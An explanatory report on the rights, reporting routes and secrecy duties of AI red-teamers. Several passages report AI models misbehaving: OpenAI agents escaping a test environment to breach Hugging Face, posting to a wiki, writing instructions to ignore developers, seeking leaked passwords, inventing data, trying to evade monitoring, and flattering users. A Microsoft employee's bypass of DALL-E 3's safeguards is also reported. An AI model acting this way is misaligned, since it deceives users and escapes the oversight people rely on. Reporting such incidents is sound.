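US federal law gives workers a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), quotes the regulation. It protects an employee who has "no reasonable alternative" and refuses in good faith to face serious injury or death from a hazardous condition at work. The rest of the rule, which appears in FindLaw's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act*, sets three further conditions:

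- A reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury.
- The danger is too urgent to wait for normal enforcement.
- The employee has, where possible, asked the employer to remove the danger without success.

OSHA adds that the employee must have had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment.

The rule is meant for dangers like the one in the leading case. *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a fact sheet from the Communications Workers of America, describes two Whirlpool employees who refused to crawl out on a screen from which a colleague had fallen. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1980. But OSHA's *Imminent Danger* warns that workers generally have no right to walk off the job because of unsafe conditions. A union can negotiate a wider right, but OSHA cannot enforce it, according to the agency's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*.

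California also bars employers from punishing people who refuse to join in conduct that "would result in a violation" of state or federal law, including regulations. This rule is in section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for employees, summarises it.

That wording is stricter than the section's rule on reporting, which requires only that employees have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. A state appeals court held in 2019 that employees who refuse to take part in an activity must show that it really would break the law. A tester who is honestly mistaken about the law may therefore be safer reporting a task than refusing it.

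According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to Californian employment law, an employee who wins can recover damages, a civil penalty of $10,000 and, since 2020, legal fees. An older *Whistleblower Protection Act* notice also mentions reinstatement. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) covers a separate rule against dismissing employees who refuse work that breaks health or safety standards.

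European Union law on dangerous work is about as narrow as the American rule. The 1989 framework directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave their workstation because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". German law goes further on matters of conscience. In 1989 Germany's Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors at a drug company who refused to develop an anti-nausea medicine because it might help soldiers keep fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer should not assign work that causes an avoidable conflict of conscience. But if the company has no other suitable work, it may be able to dismiss the employee.

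The federal rule would almost certainly not protect a tester who declines to produce graphic sexual images. The harm tends to build up over weeks, it is hard to present as an immediate danger of death or serious injury, and OSHA would have time to inspect. The EU directive has the same limits. California's rule on unlawful acts does not apply if the images are legal.

A tester's power to refuse is different if the task involves sexual images of children, because making or keeping them can be a crime even for testing. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the job involved generating sexual or child endangerment content. A California employee who refused an unlawful instruction of this kind would have a strong claim.

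Other laws may help in some cases. A tester with PTSD could ask for different duties under US disability law, although the employer does not have to remove an essential part of the job. An employer that assigned pornographic material only to women would risk a claim of sex discrimination.

A tester who declines to test a military application has even less protection in the United States, because the work poses no physical danger to the tester and is usually lawful. California's rule would help only if the task broke a law, such as an export control. Religious objectors have a better claim, because employers must accommodate religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' study came to regard weapons work as bad karma after becoming a Buddhist. Someone with a purely political objection would usually depend on the employer's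 goodwill.

In Germany the same tester could expect the company to consider giving them other work first. Their claim would be weaker if they had joined a defence team and should have foreseen the conflict.

Whether the law protects a tester who refuses to sign a result depends on what the document claims. A 2025 California law forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A tester who refused to endorse such a statement could rely on the state's protection for employees who refuse to take part in unlawful acts, but that protection probably would not cover refusing to endorse a summary that was merely optimistic.

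Refusing as a group can be safer than refusing alone. US labour law protects most employees below management level who stop work together over their own working conditions. That protection might cover a team that refused to work excessive hours on violent images. It would be harder to apply to a protest about how an army uses the model.

### Who does the work instead

The strongest practical objection to a broad right of refusal is that someone still has to do the work. A company that sells an image generator needs to know whether it will produce violent pornography, and an untested military model may be more dangerous than a tested one. If established employees can decline, managers may turn to people who can't. This happened at the Chinese company where women took over the pornographic material after men objected. A red-teamer there also told Ren and colleagues about a massive outside team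 hired solely for compliance review.

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' workshops also worried about fairness within a team. One feared that more flexible reporting tools would push work onto co-workers. Another wanted written guidelines on what was acceptable, to limit bias between employees.

Refusing on grounds of conscience may also remove the person most likely to find problems, since someone who distrusts a military system has good reason to attack it hard. The tester may answer that a successful test will mainly help the company sell the system. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends partly on whether a bad result could delay or stop the release.

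Rotating assignments can keep the burden from falling on the weakest members of a team. Pendse and colleagues suggest varying assignments, following advice for preventing exhaustion among social workers. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives some support for limiting exposure. People slept worse if they spent more hours a week on harmful content (a correlation of about 0.36) or worked on it for longer without a break (about 0.43). These correlations are moderate and do not prove that the exposure caused the poor sleep. Rotation also exposes more people to disturbing material and interrupts specialists who know a subject well. A tester with relevant trauma should be able to skip their turn.

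Asking for volunteers avoids forcing anyone, at least on paper, but people don't always know what they can tolerate. One crowdworker in *Worker Discretion Advised* realised that such tasks were unacceptable only after seeing a violent altercation. The people who volunteer most readily may be those who have become numb to harmful material, and a content worker told Zhang and colleagues that this numbness can cloud a person's judgement.

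Extra pay is fairer to people who volunteer for disturbing work, but it makes refusing harder. Some crowdworkers wanted $30 to $50 an hour, while one reported earning $12.50. Task designers feared that a large premium would tempt people to ignore the warnings. An executive at one platform proposed letting workers who declined a harmful question answer five extra harmless ones for the same money. An in-house team could similarly give testers who decline disturbing material more of the routine tests.

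All these arrangements need enough staff. One red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study said the team's testing sessions were always overbooked, and when someone on a team like that refuses work, a colleague has to work overtime to cover it. But the company decides how many testers to hire, so understaffing is a weak reason to deny them a choice. A workable rule would let testers decline disturbing content without giving reasons and military work on grounds of conscience, but would not let them stop a willing colleague from running the test. The company should also record who takes over the work, because otherwise it may not notice if the same junior employees or contractors always get it.

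## What happens to a finding inside the company

A red-teamer who finds a serious fault can write it up and argue for a fix, but more senior people decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's published rules describe this process in some detail. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the most serious dangers, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

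These rules may soon change. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the older framework. The company was still using it on 1 September, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model became the first to reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical".

### From the tester's report to the release decision

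If a red-teamer got an unreleased model to give a beginner real help in making a known biological weapon, the model would meet OpenAI's definition of a "High" capability, the level below Critical. The company's rules would then require safeguards before release.

The tester first has to get the finding taken seriously. OpenAI says it learns of possible safety incidents from sources including employee escalations, automated monitoring and user complaints. Staff then follow an internal plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Neither framework lists the severity levels or specifies who assigns them, so it is unclear how a tester could contest a low rating.

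The formal process covers only very large harms. The older framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer one sets a lower bar and covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Most everyday red-team findings, such as sexist pictures or racist chatbot replies, fall far below both thresholds. OpenAI says it also deals with lesser harms, but these frameworks don't specify who settles disputes about them.

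The teams that build safeguards then respond, for example by training the model to refuse such requests, adding a monitor or limiting who can use the model. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could still happen, the defence against each, the evidence that each defence works and the remaining risk. OpenAI mentions expert red-teaming as one way to check a defence, but does not give the person who found the fault a right to approve or reject the fix.

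The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group also receives a Capabilities Report, which is based mainly on automated tests. Human red-teaming is one of the "deep dives" the group can request for more evidence. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may decide that the model is not dangerous enough to need further action. A tester's alarming transcript could therefore have little effect on the decision unless someone puts it in the report. However, OpenAI tells the group to weigh all the available evidence, and a persistent tester can appeal to that instruction.

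The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate. A request for more tests is probably the most likely way for a red-teamer's finding to delay a launch. But OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "non-disruptive as possible" and says the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's executives can overrule the group. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without consulting it.

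The same executive makes the final decision on release and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, which makes it somewhat more independent of the decisions it reviews. But the framework doesn't require the committee to review a launch beforehand, and a reversal afterward may come too late.

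| Stage at OpenAI | Who decides | Who can overrule them | What a red-teamer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | Not public | Not public | Report the finding |
| Repair | Teams that build safeguards | Company executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Attack the new defence, if asked |
| Safety review | Safety Advisory Group; its chair has the last word | Chief executive or designee | Supply evidence |
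| Release | Chief executive or designee | Board | Raise a concern through company channels |

The executive who wants to launch the model also decides whether its safeguards are adequate, so the requirement for adequate safeguards is not an independent veto. OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The model can therefore go on sale even when a tester's finding is correct and the company follows its own rules.

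Other developers also leave the decision to senior people. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and informed the board. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on internal safety councils. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves it to executive officers or their delegates. None of these rules gives an ordinary tester a veto.

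OpenAI has described one case in which it overruled its testers. In April 2025 it updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company wrote afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the update, so OpenAI launched it. Its formal process did not at the time treat flattery as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and called the launch the wrong decision.

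The route a finding takes can also change when a company reorganises. An AI-generated news summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. If the summary is accurate, some testers may have lost the colleagues who knew how to get a finding to the right executive.

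### What reaches the system card

The public learns about a model's faults mainly from its system card. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope and results of its tests for the most serious dangers, and its reasons for releasing a major model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The company prepares a separate model report to meet its legal duties, so a red-teamer's work may be summarised several times before anyone outside reads about it.

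Some of the cuts are sensible, because a card that printed a working method for obtaining weapons advice would help people who want to misuse it. The organisers of one of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed published their full set of 38,961 attacks to help others test their models. Publishing the attacks was reasonable for an early chatbot but would be harder to defend for a model that can find unknown security flaws.

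Other omissions protect the company rather than the public. A company can publish the final score in a card without mentioning that a tester wanted another month, that the first two repairs failed or that colleagues disagreed about the severity. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the decision was close. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers record who may see the full reports, justify anything they withhold and name whoever is responsible for the repair. Those records would be useful even if the attacks stayed secret.

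It is rarely clear who edits a model or system card. OpenAI's two frameworks name no editor and do not require the testers' approval of the text. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. A red-teamer can check the published card against this summary, but must still persuade the company to correct any discrepancy.

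Embarrassing facts can remain in a system card after editing. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted to time pressure, but it didn't say whether any employee had asked for a delay.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice not to release an early version of the model. Anthropic released a later version after more training. Apollo has its own reputation to protect and could have complained if Anthropic had misrepresented its advice. An employee who gave the same advice would be in a weaker position, and system cards do not usually record whether an employee has given such advice.

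Companies sometimes release a model without a system card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not among the most advanced, or frontier, models.

A company can still launch a model after publishing a warning about it. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

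A card also can't cover events after its publication, or incidents the company prefers not to discuss. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that the company had reportedly known about it for months.

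Later that month OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing such incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically those that involve other organisations, will take longer. Legal and security obligations can delay publication of the details of any case.

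The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed alongside the procedure show why deadlines matter, because the earliest dated from the previous October, about 11 months before. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions. In another, a model looked for other people's leaked passwords for online services, failed to get the information it needed and made up earnings data. An in-house tester would want to know about both incidents before planning the next test.

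Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree. Testers therefore have a clearer role in disclosure than in the release decision, but the executives who decide the appeal may have reasons to keep the incident quiet.

### Reporting channels for a tester who is overruled

A tester who loses the argument can complain through the company's general reporting system. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out, and promises to track and investigate them. Because employees can raise concerns about how the framework is carried out, a tester can object even when the chief executive has followed every step in accepting a risk that the tester finds appalling.

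OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told staff they could take concerns to their manager or human resources, and that the company did not forbid reports to government agencies. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline that year. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) requires managers to escalate issues promptly and promises protection from retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. It also expects employees to speak up "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way". This is reasonable advice, but a manager could use it to dismiss a correct complaint for being blunt or late.

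The other large developers have published less about their policies, or rely on channels that cover the whole company.

| Company | What it has published | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full policy, and an appeal to senior leadership over undisclosed incidents | How often a complaint changes a release |
| Anthropic | In its 2025 safety policy, anonymous reports of violations to the responsible officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerns that officer | Whether a tester can use the route to contest a judgement that follows the rules |
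| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which offers a helpline and bans retaliation | Who handles a technical dispute about a model |
| Microsoft | In its 2025 AI framework, use of the company's existing channels, with anonymity if the employee wants it | Whether anyone independent of the product reviews the evidence |
| Meta | A general code of conduct and a channel for complaints | How the company treats a disagreement about model safety |

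California now requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, but anonymity is less useful to red-teamers than to most employees. If four people tested a model for weapons advice and only one found a particular attack, a detailed report would reveal who wrote it, even without a name. A vague report protects the writer better but is easier to ignore. A company could partly solve this by letting the whole team report together.

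Independent graders mostly reward transparency. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI was the only company in its AI Safety Index to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The index gave Anthropic C+ overall, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C- and Meta D, and did not grade Microsoft. In December OpenAI rose to C+ and Google DeepMind to C. These grades also cover matters such as risk assessment and information sharing, so they don't measure how safe it is to complain. OpenAI deserves the credit it gets for publishing its policy, but outsiders can't tell from the text whether managers follow it.

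No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI company employees whether they know and trust their reporting channels. The best evidence of distrust is an open letter from June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees, mostly of OpenAI, asked AI companies for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and an independent organisation. The letter shows that some insiders found the existing channels inadequate, but the signatories were a small group with strong views, so it can't be used to estimate how many others agreed.

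The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports employees of AI companies, urges them to consider three things before reporting internally: how the company treated earlier complainants, whether the report conflicts with the company's commercial aims, and whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem. If the executives already know, they learn nothing new about the model from the report, but they do learn who objects.

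AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation by companies. In more than nine out of ten cases under federal whistleblower protection laws, the employee had reported internally, so keeping a complaint inside the company does not guarantee safety. The figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, because most employees complain to their own company first and internal reports would account for most of the cases even if both routes were equally dangerous.

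### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation. Citing a New York Times report, twenty House Democrats later wrote to Sam Altman that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

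This account is a newspaper report relayed by politicians who were criticising the company, mainly for dismissing three safety researchers. The two employees may not have been red-teamers, and their exact words are not public. The wording matters because an executive who heard "we should monitor more" months before any break-in would have had less reason for alarm than one who heard that the models were already escaping.

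Representative Greg Casar, who led the October letter, had already asked OpenAI in August about the breach. The company's response referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, outside assessments and technical reports, according to his office. The lawmakers complained in October that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the employees' warnings. Because of this omission, which was not a denial, Congress learned from a newspaper about an objection that the company's executives had reportedly heard.

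OpenAI's own findings make the warnings more credible. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw its models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), discusses how far safeguards covered internal evaluations, which is close to what the two employees had reportedly complained about. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also change some things internally.

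Better monitoring might have prevented the breach. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is encouraging, although engineers who know what happened can build a monitor that catches it. An alarm also helps only if somebody stops the test, and in late May the company had let a test continue.

The executives did have a real expense to consider. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which is noticeable for a company that trains and tests models around the clock, and before July nobody could point to a disaster that would justify it. But the executives reportedly talked about shipping dates without addressing whether the employees were right about the monitoring, and finishing a test sooner isn't worthwhile if the model escapes from it.

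OpenAI's formal process was also poorly suited to handling the warning, because it mostly starts from a planned release. The Preparedness Framework does cover some systems that OpenAI uses only internally, and it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But the main reports and recommendations are about whether to deploy the finished model, and someone who says a test is itself dangerous needs a decision before the test continues.

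OpenAI has since moved towards filling this gap. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Red-teamers would benefit most if the rules also named someone with a duty to stop a run while colleagues investigate a warning.

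Investigators may eventually establish what the executives knew. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent by state attorneys general in August, demands all materials about concerns, complaints or recommendations on extra safeguards in model testing, including human monitoring. If the two employees put their warnings in writing, the demand should cover them.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

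In an earlier case at Microsoft, an employee kept pressing his concerns after the company had answered them internally. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager, tested the company's image generator in his spare time. He was not a member of its AI Red Team, so nobody had assigned him the work and no red-team manager was responsible for following up his reports.

In December 2023 Jones found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's tool. He reported it inside Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

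Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024 and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March. By then he was also complaining about the tool's ordinary output, telling CNBC that it had produced sexualised, violent pictures of women and images of teenagers with assault rifles. He wanted Microsoft to take the product down until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and change its age rating.

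Microsoft disputed part of Jones's account. It said the technique he had reported did not get past the safety filters in its own image products, and that it had encouraged him to use its internal channels so it could check his findings before he went public. Companies need time to verify a report, and an employee can mistake an ugly picture for a failed safeguard. But Jones had already reported the problem internally, and the disagreement about one technique did not explain the violent pictures.

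Microsoft kept the tool available, but within days of CNBC's report on his March letters, it began blocking some of the prompts that had produced the images.

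## Non-disclosure agreements and other duties of secrecy

Shane Jones tested Microsoft's image generator in his spare time, but he deleted his open letter when the company's lawyers told him to. Full-time red-teamers have even less freedom to speak, because almost everything they know about a model's faults comes from their job. They are usually bound by several duties of secrecy at once, so a company can drop one and still leave them able to disclose little more than before.

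The table describes common American arrangements. Contracts vary, and some laws override them.

| Duty | What it covers | How long it lasts | Who can waive it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement signed on hiring | Most non-public information learned at work | The job and usually longer, often with no end date | The company | Dismissal, a court order, damages |
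| Trade secret law | Information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect | As long as it stays secret | The owner | A court order, damages and, in criminal cases, prison |
| Internal information rules | Restricted data, documents, message channels, contact with the press | The job | Whoever the company authorises | Discipline or dismissal |
| Review before publication | Papers, talks and posts about the work | Usually the job | The company's reviewers | A blocked paper, discipline or dismissal |
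| Exit agreement | Whatever the leaver signs, sometimes including the agreement's own existence | As written, sometimes for life | The company, usually in writing | Severance pay or damages; at OpenAI until 2024, possibly vested equity |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts | As written | The company, or both sides if the promise is mutual | The penalties in the contract that contains it |
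| Lawyer–client privilege | Confidential communications made to get or give legal advice | Indefinitely, unless waived | The company | Dismissal or a lawsuit for a tester who leaks; loss of the privilege for a company that shares too widely |

### Secrecy during employment

Developers rarely publish the confidentiality agreements that new employees sign. OpenAI (2026) wrote in January that its agreements forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, because of the technology's implications for US national security. Employees have complained that such agreements cover much more than trade secrets. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024 objected that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

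A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post about the company's exit agreements. The commenter wrote that any criticism based on what a person saw inside a company would break the confidentiality agreement, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The commenter was not a lawyer, and much depends on the wording of each contract. But a red-teamer's most useful criticism is nearly always based on inside knowledge, so the confidentiality agreement signed on the first day probably matters more than a non-disparagement clause.

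Trade secret law can apply even to someone who never signed anything. A reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards might count as a trade secret, because it is valuable and the company tries to hide it. A complaint that the team had only four days for a test is a much weaker candidate, since a rival could do little with it. The company must also allege enough facts to support its claim. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that a court dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI, which had hired some of xAI's staff, because xAI had not met this requirement, but let it try again. That dispute was between two companies over recruitment, and a claim against a former tester who had spoken about safety in general terms would probably be harder still.

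Internal rules are easier to enforce, because a company can discipline an employee without going to court. Misconduct under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 2026 includes any "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", mishandling restricted data, and taking documents out of the company's IT system "unless protected by law". Under the same policy, OpenAI expects staff to report colleagues who break these rules and encourages them to report gaps in red-teaming. A tester who emailed a transcript home to support a report about red-teaming gaps could be investigated, and would need to know the law well to be sure that the legal exception applied. OpenAI cited its rules on handling sensitive information when it dismissed three researchers in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

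Secrecy also applies between colleagues. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to giving at least 200 employees the full text of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. A red-teamer who receives only the redacted version may be unable to check how the full report used their findings.

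Employees usually need approval before they publish a paper or give a talk. A reviewer may catch a working attack left in by mistake, but may also ask for wording more favorable to the company. Reuters reported that in 2020 Google introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. These authors were researchers, not red-teamers. A red-teamer's paper would give such a reviewer more to object to, because it is about the technology's failures.

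### Red-teaming under lawyers

A company can keep some results out of court by having its lawyers direct the tests. Lawyer–client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The company is the client, so a tester cannot waive the privilege, even for a report the tester wrote.

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain why companies want to keep red-teaming confidential. Careful red-teaming produces many records, and someone suing over a harmful model could use them to prove that the company knew about a fault and did too little. The three work at law firms and are advising companies, not testers, though Leong also co-wrote the newspaper essay about the emotional toll of red-teaming on which Pendse and colleagues relied.

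Most US courts apply a "primary purpose" test to decide whether attorney-client privilege protects a communication. The judge weighs the legal and business reasons for it, and the privilege applies if the main purpose was legal advice. Suppose a company's lawyer commissions a test of whether its recruitment model breaks discrimination law. The report has a good chance of staying private if the instructions state what advice the results will support and the report connects each biased answer to a legal rule. A report on a general search for faults before a launch has a much poorer chance. Copying a lawyer into the emails would not help, since courts do not protect routine business work just because a lawyer took part.

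Eichen and colleagues suggest running separate legal and business tests, with different people on each. Their model is the retailer Target, which investigated a breach of its customers' data twice, once for business purposes and once under outside lawyers. The court protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure. But in 2020, under a related rule about documents prepared for lawsuits, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its own data breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway. No court had ruled on AI red-teaming when Eichen and colleagues wrote, and they did not guarantee that their approach would work.

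A company can lose the privilege by sharing too much. If it gives regulators or the public part of the results, a court may make it disclose the rest, especially if it chose the flattering parts. Passing the report to employees who don't need it can also endanger the privilege. Eichen and colleagues therefore advise companies to show the report to as few people as possible and to reveal little or nothing to anyone else. This may be sound legal advice, but it is poor safety practice, because the engineers who repair the model may need to see the exact attack, and a business red team that cannot read the legal team's report may never think of trying that attack.

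Privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. If the recruitment model ranked women below equally qualified men, the other side's lawyer could not read the tester's report but could ask the tester under oath whether the model did this. The lawyer could also ask an employee who knows about the fault only from the privileged report. But someone has to sue first and then ask the right question, so privilege can still keep a fault hidden for a long time.

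Legal privilege may also hamper a tester who complains. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not promise to refrain from claiming privilege over discussions of employees' reports and the resulting investigations. A tester who sued for retaliation might therefore be unable to see what the company's lawyers had written about them. OpenAI's policy gives its Compliance team the central role in handling reports, which could reduce the problem if lawyers take part in fewer of those discussions.

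### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement was for departing staff in general, and none of the published accounts mentions red-teamers specifically.

It relied on two documents. The first was a separation letter, which said that departing employees with vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them (quoted from Vox by the blogger Hasnain). The second was the release itself, which prohibited "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" meant to harm OpenAI's reputation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces that clause and two others, which required departing employees to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and made anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

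The equity was a large part of many employees' pay and could be worth millions of dollars. Employees who refused to sign risked losing it or being unable to sell it, while those who signed could neither criticise OpenAI nor explain why they were keeping quiet. Gizmodo reported that some had just a week to decide. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

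Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. But departing employees who read the letter had no way of knowing that, so the threat could pressure them to sign even if the company never carried it out.

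Sam Altman then apologised. In a post quoted by *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and wrote that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox soon obtained company documents that contained the equity provisions and were signed by Altman and Kwon. The signatures don't settle what Altman understood at the time, since an executive can sign a long legal document without taking in every clause. That excuse is weaker for Kwon, who had also signed the separation letter, which stated the condition in plain language. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees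 about how much he had known. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration was part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It began releasing most of them from their existing non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual.

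OpenAI's release emails differed. In one version, the company said it did not intend to enforce the agreement, while in another it lifted only the clauses on criticism and solicitation. A former employee from 2017 noticed that the narrower version let them criticise OpenAI but not mention the promise they had made. They wrote to human resources and got permission to mention it. The commenter from METR wondered whether an email had any legal force, because the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

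*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. That estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of signatures, and three people on the list replied that they had never signed. The post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest stronger evidence that they were not.

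How much the agreement restricted people is also debatable. The commenter from METR later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable, and had always assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. A more cautious person with more money at stake might have assumed that it did. Whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator in 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblowers Blog reported that their lawyers listed federal laws that the agreements might violate.

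### What departing employees sign now

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* confirms that OpenAI has abandoned the policy that tied vested equity to a non-disparagement agreement. Former staff still have to keep trade secrets. A red-teamer who leaves OpenAI today can call its testing careless without breaking the standard exit terms, but could get into trouble for disclosing the details needed to support that criticism.

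Anthropic also changed its terms in 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that it had never linked non-disparagement to vested equity but had routinely included such clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Departing employees therefore had less to lose by refusing to sign than at OpenAI, typically some severance pay rather than shares they had already earned. McCandlish said the company was removing the clauses and that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose that. Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, such as mutual agreements.

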